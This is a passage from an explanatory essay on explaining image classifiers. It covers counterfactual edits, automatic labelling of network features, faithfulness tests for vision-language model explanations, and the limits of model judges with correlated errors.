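The most likely reason is that metal is hard to remove from a CLEVR scene. To delete a concept, one model locates every object that matches the description and another paints background over it. A typical scene contains several metal objects, and if even one remains, the classifier still correctly detects metal and its decision stays the same. If the software erased each object 80 per cent of the time, it would remove a single cyan object from 80 per cent of scenes, but all four metal objects from only about 41 per cent (0.8⁴).

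The results for the ViT support this explanation. The rule "metal object" had an effect of 37.4 per cent, and the narrower rule "red metal object" had an effect of 36.4 per cent. Adding a red metal object to a scene without metal should change the decision, but removing one should usually leave other metal objects in the scene. The narrower rule's effect must therefore come mostly from additions. If removing all metal had worked well, the broader rule would have scored much higher.

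The pattern across rules fits too. Both rules about material alone score low, while "red metal object" and "yellow rubber object" score high. The editor can evidently draw metal and rubber well enough, and few scenes contain more than one or two yellow rubber objects.

The effect therefore depends on both the classifier and the image editor, and a low score may only mean that the edit failed. Comparing rules for the same classifier is safer than treating the score as an absolute grade, but even then the scores can be close. For the ViT, the true rule scored one percentage point higher than "red metal object", a difference of about two of the 200 images.

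### Faces and driving scenes

Zablocki and colleagues next examined a classifier that sorts photographs of celebrities into "old" and "young". Nobody knows the rule it actually uses. The language model generated 27 candidate concepts for "old", and six passed the correlation filter.

| Concept added or removed | Effect (CaCE) | Necessary and sufficient | Directed information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 11.5% | 16.0% | 16.5% |
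| Wrinkles around the eyes | 6.5% | 7.0% | 20.7% |
| Wrinkles on the forehead | 6.5% | 7.0% | 26.4% |
| Wrinkles on the neck | 3.0% | 3.5% | 28.1% |
| Drooping eyelids | 2.5% | 4.0% | 15.4% |
| Receding hairline | 2.0% | 5.0% | 29.9% |
| Glasses and both forehead and eye wrinkles | 26.8% | 28.9% | 65.6% |

Here the edits changed the ranking. A receding hairline had the strongest correlation with "old" but the smallest effect, while glasses had a weak correlation and the largest effect. Zablocki and colleagues suspect that the classifier learned an association between glasses and age from its training data. The gap between the two scores for glasses means that the edit changed the decision in the unexpected direction in about nine of the 200 photographs.

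They interpret the low scores of single concepts as a sign that the classifier is robust and doesn't depend heavily on any one of them. The CLEVR results suggest that the scores could also be low because the editor draws wrinkles and hairlines unconvincingly. Glasses may have come first partly because they are easy to add and remove. The smallest effects are also unstable. The effect of a receding hairline is 6.5 per cent in the 2024 version of the study and 2.0 per cent in the later version.

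Combining concepts raised the effect to 26.8 per cent, but it also changed more of the face, and larger edits may change more decisions regardless of what they show. Comparing it with an edit of similar size that has nothing to do with age, such as adding a scarf and earrings, would help show whether the increase came from the concepts or the size of the edit, but the study doesn't include this comparison.

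The third test used a classifier that decides from a photograph of the road whether a car can turn right. Its developers had deliberately trained it to answer "cannot turn right" whenever vehicles were in the left lane. GIFT produced 13 candidate concepts, three of which had substantial effects: dense traffic (51 per cent), dense traffic in the left lane (45 per cent) and dense traffic close to the car (27 per cent).

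The second of these is the planted bias, which other approaches missed. A language model asked to guess likely biases from the class names did not suggest the left lane. The left lane was also missing when the researchers replaced the change captions with separate descriptions of each image. In an earlier user study, 65 per cent of people who saw counterfactuals found the bias, while those who saw only ordinary images with the classifier's decisions did not.

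This result is useful because nobody had to suspect the left lane in advance, but it comes from one classifier with one bias and isn't directly comparable with the 65 per cent. GIFT put the bias on a list of candidates, and someone would still have to recognise it as a fault. The general concept of dense traffic also scored higher than the bias, perhaps because adding traffic to a road usually puts some of it in the left lane. Adding vehicles everywhere except the left lane would show how much of the 51 per cent is due to the bias.

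The threshold in the correlation filter can also determine whether a bias is found. In the 2024 version of the study, the left-lane concept had a directed information of only 10.3 per cent, so the 15 per cent threshold used for faces would have removed it before anyone edited an image.

### Methods that begin with words

Other methods, such as Kazimi and colleagues' DiffEx, prepare their vocabulary before examining a classifier's decision. In *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022) wanted to explain why a network misclassifies a particular image, for example by labelling a zebra as an African hunting dog. They compiled a library of 170 concepts, including objects, settings, textures and image qualities such as blurriness.

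For each concept, they collected 100 pictures that show it and 100 that do not, and learned a vector from the network's activations, as in TCAV. They discarded concepts that the network's activations could not predict with at least 70 per cent accuracy, which left 168. To explain a mistake, they look for a small set of concepts whose addition or removal would correct it:

$$\min_{w}\ L_{CE}\bigl(y,\ t(b(x)+w\tilde C)\bigr)+\alpha\|w\|_1+\beta\|w\|_2$$

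The lower part *b* of the network turns the image *x* into activations, and the upper part *t* turns these into a prediction. *C̃* contains the concept vectors, and *w* sets how much of each to add. The term *L_CE* penalises predictions other than the correct class *y*. The other two terms keep the weights in *w* small and most of them at zero, so that the explanation includes only a few concepts. For the misclassified zebra, the explanation might be more stripes and fewer polka dots.

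Limits on *w* keep the changes plausible. The search can't add a concept the image already has or remove one it lacks, and it can't add more of a concept than the most extreme example in the data contains. The method changes only the activations and produces no altered image, so it avoids artefacts from a generator. But this also means nobody can look at the result and notice that the words don't fit.

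If the cause of a mistake is missing from the concept library, the search will still return the weighted combination of the library's concepts that best corrects the prediction. Suppose a skin classifier fails on one clinic's photographs because image compression left a faint pattern in them. If the library has no entry for that pattern, the explanation might be a mixture of "blurriness" and "greenness". Abid and colleagues allow for concepts that software discovers automatically, but someone would then have to name them.

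*Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) describes CounTEX, a method that derives its concepts from text. This avoids collecting labelled pictures, which the researchers consider costly and a possible source of human bias. Adding a concept takes only a word or phrase. But CounTEX can only choose from the concepts it is given, so someone still has to think of them.

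The failure of such a list can be informative. In *V-CECE*, Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues criticise earlier methods for assuming that a classifier uses the same concepts as people, and they propose a way to test this. Their method lists the objects in an image and in a similar image from another class. It then finds the insertions, deletions and substitutions with the lowest total weight that would turn one list into the other, where a substitution weighs less if the two objects are close in meaning. An image editor makes these edits one at a time until the classifier's decision changes.

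On a collection of driving scenes, the edits changed the decisions of convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, in 84.8 to 88.9 per cent of cases. Methods with full access to the classifier almost always succeeded. Spanos and colleagues conclude that these networks do not reason like people. The failures may not support so strong a conclusion, because the editor may have drawn some objects badly, and its images got worse as the number of edits grew. A success also doesn't prove that the classifier shares the human concept. The researchers warn about a case in which the editor paints a blob resembling a bus and the decision changes. Viewers conclude that the bus mattered, though the classifier may have reacted to a shift in the pixels.

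### Text without counterfactual pairs

DEXTER and TEXTER produce text without comparing an image with its counterfactual. In *DEXTER* (2025), Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues search for text prompts that make a diffusion model produce images to which the classifier responds strongly. A language model then uses these images to write a report on the patterns and biases associated with each class. The method needs neither the classifier's training data nor correct labels, so it can be used when a company releases a model but keeps its data private.

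An image that strongly activates a classifier usually contains much that is irrelevant to the decision, and there is no original to compare it with. GIFT's ablation suggests this matters, since descriptions of individual images were much less useful than descriptions of changes. The search is also limited to text prompts, so a property that no prompt can produce will probably be missing from the images and therefore from the report.

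Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, introduce TEXTER, which isolates the features inside the classifier that matter most for a decision and creates images that emphasise them. It then uses CLIP, a network that represents pictures and texts in a common space, to retrieve the texts closest to these images. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the classifier's internal activity as a large set of features with only a few active at once, makes the results easier to interpret, particularly for transformers. Yamauchi and colleagues report that TEXTER's explanations are more faithful than those of existing methods.

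Focusing on the features behind a decision addresses one weakness of describing whole images. But a search for the closest text returns a result even when no text is close. If an image shows a feature that people have no word for, the search would return the nearest description available, which would look the same as a good match unless the method also reported the distance.

### Familiar words for an unfamiliar change

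Language models learn to describe images from descriptions that people wrote. A captioner given a counterfactual pair with an unfamiliar change will therefore describe the change in familiar terms, and may replace a new concept with the nearest known one. Schut and colleagues had the same worry about describing AlphaZero's ideas, but a captioner makes the substitution automatically, hundreds of times, possibly without anyone noticing.

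Sammani and Deligiannis's *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations* makes a related criticism of older systems that explain a classifier in sentences. These systems use a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations, so its output reflects what the annotators wanted to read rather than how the classifier reached its decision. GIFT's captioners are not trained on such explanations, but their vocabulary still comes from people.

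The captioner in the CLEVR experiments had a limited vocabulary. It had learned from pairs in which objects changed colour or material, moved, appeared or disappeared, but never changed shape or size. Zablocki and colleagues found that it could not describe changes in shape or size, so they left out all rules about them. This was reasonable for testing the rest of the method, but it means that every rule in the test involved changes the captioner could describe. The 11 successes out of 12 therefore provide no evidence about unfamiliar concepts.

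General vision-language models have a much larger vocabulary, but their captions can make another kind of substitution, giving the classifier's decision in place of a visible change. In one example, the caption for a counterfactual from "old" to "young" lists smoother skin and brighter eyes, then adds that the person appears younger. A medical captioner might similarly write that a retina "looks healthier", which would be true of every pair and would not identify what changed.

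### Where GIFT could catch the mistake

A classifier might respond to a fine mottling of the retina that ophthalmologists have no term for. If the mottling makes the vessels' edges look slightly broader in the counterfactuals, the captioner could write "wider vessels".

The counterfactual pairs show the mottling if the generator can draw it, and someone who looked at them might notice that the captions leave something out. The captioning step introduces the error, and after that the language model works only with text.

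Reading many captions together helps against random mistakes, which differ from one pair to the next, but it won't correct this error, because the same wrong description recurs and looks like strong evidence. The result may be worse if the captions vary, with some mentioning vessels and others the background or sharpness. Inconsistent descriptions of a consistent change are a clue that the change has no ready name. The language model may miss this clue because its prompt includes an instruction to concentrate on recurring factors and a warning that the rest may be irrelevant.

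The correlation filter is also likely to let the label through. It uses a vision-language model to identify which photographs show wide vessels, and that model may make the same mistake as the captioner and pick out the photographs with mottling. Its output would then agree well with the classifier's decisions. Even if the model identified wide vessels correctly, they would still correlate with the classifier's decisions if mottled retinas often have wide vessels too.

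The image edits are most likely to catch the mistake, because the editor has to draw what the label describes. If it widens the vessels without adding mottling, the classifier's decision should stay the same and the label should get a low score. But if mottling and wide vessels usually occur together in the editor's training images, it may add mottling too, and the wrong label will pass.

A low score is also hard to interpret, since correct labels can have one. If the captioner had lacked a word for metal, the best possible rule for the two classifiers trained to find red metal objects would have been "red object", which had an effect of 42.9 per cent for the ResNet and 43.4 per cent for the ViT. Both scores are higher than those of the correct rules "metal object" and "rubber object" for the classifiers trained on them. An incomplete label in familiar words can therefore score higher than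 a correct one, so no fixed threshold would separate the two kinds of label.

Checking each edited image would remove some of the ambiguity. If an ophthalmologist confirms that the vessels in the edited photographs are clearly wider and the classifier still doesn't respond, the label "wider vessels" is probably wrong. This test can't identify the correct concept, though.

Combining rules could even hide the gap. "Wider vessels and a darker background" may come closer to mottling than either description alone, so it scores higher and the analyst seems to be making progress. In the red metal case, combining rules produced the true rule because the captioner's vocabulary already contained both parts, but for an unfamiliar concept it may just produce a longer approximation.

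Researchers could easily let the captioner answer that it sees a difference it can't describe, an option human experts should have too. They could then send the pairs that get this answer to people, or group them by the change in their latent codes, which requires no words. It is unclear whether current models would use this answer reliably, because they also report differences that don't exist.

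Researchers could also use Zablocki and colleagues' CLEVR set-up to measure how often GIFT substitutes a familiar word. They could train a classifier to detect large objects, then run GIFT with the captioner that cannot describe size. Any rule it produced about colour or material would be a substitution, and the rule's effect would show how convincing a wrong label can look. Repeating the run with a captioner that can describe size would show how much of the problem a larger vocabulary solves.

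## Testing whether a label is correct

One way to test a label is to check whether it predicts where the concept is active. If the label is "wide vessels", the concept should be active in images with wide vessels and inactive in others. The other way is to change what the label names and check whether the model responds. GIFT does both, and the two tests can give conflicting results, as they did for the receding hairline in its test on faces.

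### Predicting where a concept is active

In the Microsoft Research study *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) concentrate on prediction. They label concepts inside general-purpose image networks, using computer-generated faces, tissue samples from head and neck cancers, and satellite photographs. Most of the concepts are sparse autoencoder features, which count as active in an image if their value is above zero. For the faces, they also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a known attribute such as "beard" from the network's activations.

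A vision-language model, either GPT-4.1 or Qwen3-VL-8B, receives images in which a concept is active and usually some in which it is not, and writes a short label for the difference. GPT-4.1 then receives the label and up to 200 new images, half of them with the concept active, and judges whether the label applies to each. The Semantic Label Quality scores compare these judgments with the activations.

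Suppose a concept is active in 10 of 20 retinal photographs and its label is "wide vessels". The judge finds wide vessels in 6 of the 10 active photographs and in 2 of the others. Precision is the share of photographs given the label in which the concept is active, here 6 of 8, or 0.75. Recall is the share of active photographs that receive the label, here 6 of 10, or 0.6. The F1 score combines them:

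$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\times 0.75\times 0.6}{0.75+0.6}\approx 0.67$$

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* why a test needs to measure both precision and recall. They imagine a unit that responds only to pets and try it on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "dog" is too narrow but has perfect precision, because the unit is active for every dog. "Animal" is too broad but has perfect recall. Only five of the 18 scores they examined, including F1, reliably fell when a label became too narrow or too broad. Researchers often show people the images that activate a unit most and ask whether the label fits. This measures only recall, so it can't catch a label that is too broad.

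When half the test images are active, F1 can still score a label that fits every image as highly as a more specific one. The label "blood vessels" fits all 20 retinal photographs, which gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, the same F1 as "wide vessels". Meissen and colleagues appear to have fixed this by also computing F1 for the absence of the concept and averaging the two. They don't state this, but their figures fit it. For example, they report an F1 of 0.43 for a label with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.55, where the formula above would give 0.64. In the retinal example, the average is 0.70 for "wide vessels" and 0.33 for "blood vessels", while random answers would score about 0.5.

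The balanced test set still makes precision look better than it would be in practice. For the faces, the autoencoder has 512 features and about 20 are active in each image, so a typical feature is active in about 4 per cent of images. If the judge made mistakes at the same rates as in the retinal example, precision on a representative sample would fall from 0.75 to about 0.11, meaning that the concept would be active in only about one in nine photographs given the label.

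### Counterfactual pairs against ordinary images

Meissen and colleagues also tested whether counterfactual pairs lead to better labels. To make each pair, they move an image's code along the concept direction to a high and a low level of the concept, and a diffusion model turns both codes into images. The two images should differ only in the concept. They compare this with a simpler method, which shows the labelling model images in which the concept is active beside random images in which it is inactive. The table gives the average F1 as a percentage.

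| Images shown for comparison | Faces, GPT-4.1 | Faces, Qwen3-VL-8B | Tissue, GPT-4.1 | Satellite, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 52.9 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random inactive images | 65.9 | 66.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Similar real images (better of two versions) | 59.7 | 59.0 | 64.1 | 61.8 |
| Counterfactual pairs | 67.2 | 64.7 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

Counterfactual pairs came first in only one of the four columns. They led by 1.3 points there, more than the 0.6 points that Meissen and colleagues attribute to the choice of test images, but the order reversed with Qwen. On tissue and satellite images, the pairs produced worse labels than showing no comparison images.

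The researchers' explanation is that many face concepts are removable parts, such as glasses or a hat. Concepts in the other two collections often describe the whole scene, such as "open water" or densely packed cells, and it is unclear what an image of open water should look like without the open water. GIFT's good results on scenes made of separate objects fit this explanation. A weak generator could also be a reason, but probably not for the satellite images. When the researchers turned unaltered codes into images and encoded these again, the new codes matched the originals better for satellite images than for faces (a cosine similarity of 0.84 against 0.75). They do not report this figure for tissue.

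Some choices unrelated to counterfactuals mattered more. Increasing the number of examples from 1 to 24 raised the score from 48.2 to 60.9 for faces, from 64.3 to 68.1 for tissue and from 63.4 to 69.7 for satellite images. Most of the gain came from the first eight examples.

The best range of activations to sample from also varied between collections. For faces, labels improved when the examples came from the fifth of active images with the strongest activations. For the other two collections, sampling from roughly the upper half worked better, and using only the most extreme images reduced the scores to 63.6 for tissue and 65.0 for satellite photographs. One tissue feature seemed to represent pale staining, but the images that activate such a feature most may be empty slides. A label based only on a concept's few strongest examples may therefore describe an unusual case instead of the concept.

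Newer models have succeeded both GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B, so the scores probably understate how well labelling works now. The ranking of the strategies may also have changed, since it differed between these two models.

### What a high score can hide

Meissen and colleagues checked the method with their linear probes for 14 facial attributes, whose correct names they knew. The correct names scored 88.2 on average, falling short of 100 partly because the probes make mistakes. Labels written from random comparison images scored 85.2, and those written from counterfactual pairs scored 87.5.

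These averages are close, but some of the labels are wrong. With random comparison images, "red lipstick" was labelled "Dark/Black Lipstick", and "dark hair" was labelled "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)". If the other 12 labels scored as well as the correct names, these two scored only about 21 points lower each. The check is also weak evidence about unfamiliar concepts, because all 14 attributes have everyday names.

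In an appendix, the researchers work out how high a wrong label can score. Let φ be the F1 with which the feature tracks the concept it really represents, and let *c* be the share of images with that concept to which the wrong label also applies, and vice versa. If the feature's mistakes are unrelated to this overlap, then

$$F_1\approx c\,\varphi$$

Suppose a feature tracks a fine mottling of the retina with φ = 0.95, and 80 per cent of mottled retinas also have wide vessels, and vice versa. The wrong label "wide vessels" then scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. A correct label for a less reliable feature with φ = 0.76 would score the same. Telling the two cases apart requires images in which the vessels are wide but the retina isn't mottled, or the reverse, rather than more images of the same kind. If such images are rare, someone has to create them.

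### Changing what the label names

The second test creates such images. GIFT's low scores were hard to interpret because the edits may have failed. Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing (EDCT), a method developed at Mercedes-Benz for a related problem, adds a way to check the edits.

EDCT tests the explanations that vision-language models give for their answers. In an example from *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025), a model identifies the sport in a photograph as rugby and cites the oval ball. An image editor replaces the ball with a round football, and the model receives the same question again. It still answers "rugby" and still cites an oval ball, so it either misread the new image or relied on something other than the ball's shape.

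In general, a language model extracts the visual features that an explanation cites and writes an instruction for changing them. After the edit, a judge scores the new answer and the new explanation separately, giving each a 1 if it is consistent with the change and a 0 if it isn't. The final score is the product of these two scores, averaged over all edits.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest score, 0.674, on 120 questions about everyday photographs. Its score fell to 0.555 when Qwen3-235B replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model that extracts the features and judges the answers, but only to 0.657 with a different image editor. The 2025 version also had no automatic check that the edit had worked.

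Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026), in *EDCT-Bench*, added one. A language model reads the edit instruction to identify the object that should change. An object detector and a segmentation model then outline that object, in the edited image if the edit adds something and in the original otherwise. After aligning the two images, software marks every pixel whose colour or local structure has clearly changed. The edit passes if

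$$r_{\text{in}}>0.10\quad\text{and}\quad r_{\text{out}}<0.30$$

where *r_in* is the share of changed pixels inside the outline and *r_out* is the share outside it. An edit that fails gets one more attempt, which rescues about a fifth of the failures, and the researchers exclude the rest.

The new version also corrects the judge's scoring instructions from the 2025 version, which treated an unchanged answer as a sign of inconsistency. If a model recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, it should still recognise the car after the headlights are removed. The new version therefore accepts an unchanged answer if the remaining evidence supports it and the explanation no longer cites what the edit removed. Similarly, the label "headlights" may correctly name something a classifier uses even if removing the headlights doesn't change its decision, so it helps to record the classifier's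 score too.

On 300 questions, including some about driving and spatial relations, Gemini 2.5 Flash again scored highest, at 0.60, and five other models scored between 0.44 and 0.57. Two people checked a sample of the edits. They agreed on 88 of the 100 that both could score, and the automatic score matched their verdict on 83 of those 88. These figures are not corrected for chance agreement.

Ding and colleagues caution that a pass means only that the test found no inconsistency, which does not prove that the explanation describes the model's internal process.

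Adding such a check to GIFT would remove many failed edits, but these thresholds are too loose for testing labels. If the object fills 5 per cent of the image, an edit could change an area outside the object larger than a quarter of the whole image and still pass. If a scene has four metal balls of equal size and the editor removes one, about 25 per cent of the outlined area changes, so the edit passes although three metal balls remain. Running the detector again on the edited image would find the remaining balls. The check also confirms only where the image changed, not what it changed into. It would reject most edits that affect the whole image, such as a slight loss of sharpness.

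The two tests together are more informative than either alone, although each combination of results has more than one explanation.

| Label predicts activity | Edit changes the model's response | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The label is correct, or the editor also changed a property that accompanies it |
| Yes | No | The label names something that accompanies the real concept, the edit failed, or other evidence was enough |
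| No | Yes | The judge can't recognise the concept, the label covers only part of it, or the edit changed something else |
| No | No | The label is wrong, or neither the judge nor the editor can handle what it names |

### When the judge cannot recognise the concept

The prediction test depends on a judge who can see whether a label applies. If a factor *r* for how well the judge recognises the property is added to the formula, a label scores roughly *c* × φ × *r*. Suppose a labelling model correctly writes "fine mottling of the retina", but the judge recognises mottling poorly, with an *r* of 0.6. The correct label scores 0.95 × 0.6, or 0.57, while the wrong label "wide vessels" scores 0.76 if the judge recognises wide vessels perfectly.

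The test is less reliable if the judge tends to make the same mistakes as the labelling model, which can also happen in GIFT's correlation filter. If both models mistake mottling for wide vessels, the wrong label's score approaches 0.95.

Vision-language models are especially likely to be unreliable when the difference between images is faint. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) tested 12 of these models on differences between images. As the area that differed shrank, the share of self-contradictory responses rose from 16.5 to 37.5 per cent for Claude 4.5 Haiku and from 5.0 to 22.8 per cent for GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that models that can't see a difference tend to guess or rely on common associations in language instead of expressing uncertainty. The wording of a label may also matter, since *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) links over-reliance on text to a preference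 for informative-sounding answers.

It is common to use the same model to write labels and to test them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) describes a test in which MedGemma 27B, a medical vision-language model, writes a description of a feature from five images. A separate copy of MedGemma is then given the same five images and must pick the right description from a list of five. The other four descriptions belong to randomly chosen features, so "wider vessels" could easily be the best match on the list even if the feature responds to mottling. Reusing the images makes the test even easier, and Oikarinen and colleagues recommend writing a label from one set of images and testing it on another.

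Using a judge from another company may not be a complete remedy, because models from different companies can make the same mistakes in seeing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' mistakes are correlated, more strongly for models from the same developer and for more accurate models. Shared mistakes are a bigger worry here than a judge's bias towards its own output. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that every vision-language model it tested favoured its own output, and found the same bias in most pairings of models from the Qwen family. But the Microsoft study shows no consistent sign of this bias. GPT-4.1 was the judge throughout, and with random comparison images it gave Qwen's labels for faces a slightly higher average score than its own. This makes sense, because the judge applies a label to images instead of rating how good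 the label sounds.

Adding judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language-model judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21. By the standard formula for correlated measurements, *n* judges with an average correlation ρ are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For ten judges this gives 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5, which is the figure that Hossain and colleagues report. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five. If no model has learned to recognise mottling, they will all miss it together.

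### Checks by people and by measurement

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. For image labels, ophthalmologists could mark wide vessels in 100 photographs without knowing which ones activate the feature. If the judge's answers differ from theirs, its score is weak evidence about the label. A low score from a judge that agrees with the ophthalmologists probably means the label is wrong.

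*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) reports a small study comparing automated scores with people's. One model captioned each square of a four-by-four grid over an image. A language model then used the captions to label a feature and predict how active it would be in each square. Sixteen people did a similar task with the images themselves. Across 14 images, the language model's scores correlated with people's at 0.62, with a wide 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.87. The survey covered only two features, "branches" and "water", both very easy to name.

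As a control, Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions among the squares. The average score fell from 0.35 to about zero, so the captions did carry information. But the researchers warn that a low score can come from the captioner or the language model as well as from a feature that is hard to interpret.

Measurements can replace the judge for some labels. If the label is "wide vessels", software can measure vessel width in every photograph, and researchers can compare the widths with the feature's activations. To separate vessel width from mottling, they could compare photographs with similar vessel widths and check whether the feature's activation still varies.

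Teaching people by example could test a concept that has no correct label yet. A good place to start is the 281 of 512 face features in the Microsoft study for which neither random images nor counterfactual pairs produced a label with an F1 above 0.75. Some of these features may represent nothing coherent, some may have a familiar name that the labelling model missed, and some may have a correct label that GPT-4.1 couldn't apply.

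Researchers could ask one group of people to apply the existing labels to a sample of these features, and train a second group using only images that do and don't activate each feature. If the first group succeeds with a label where GPT-4.1 failed, the failure came from GPT-4.1 rather than the label. If the first group fails but the second learns to sort new images, the feature represents something people can see, but the label doesn't describe it. If both groups fail, the feature may have no single meaning, or it may respond to something people can't see.
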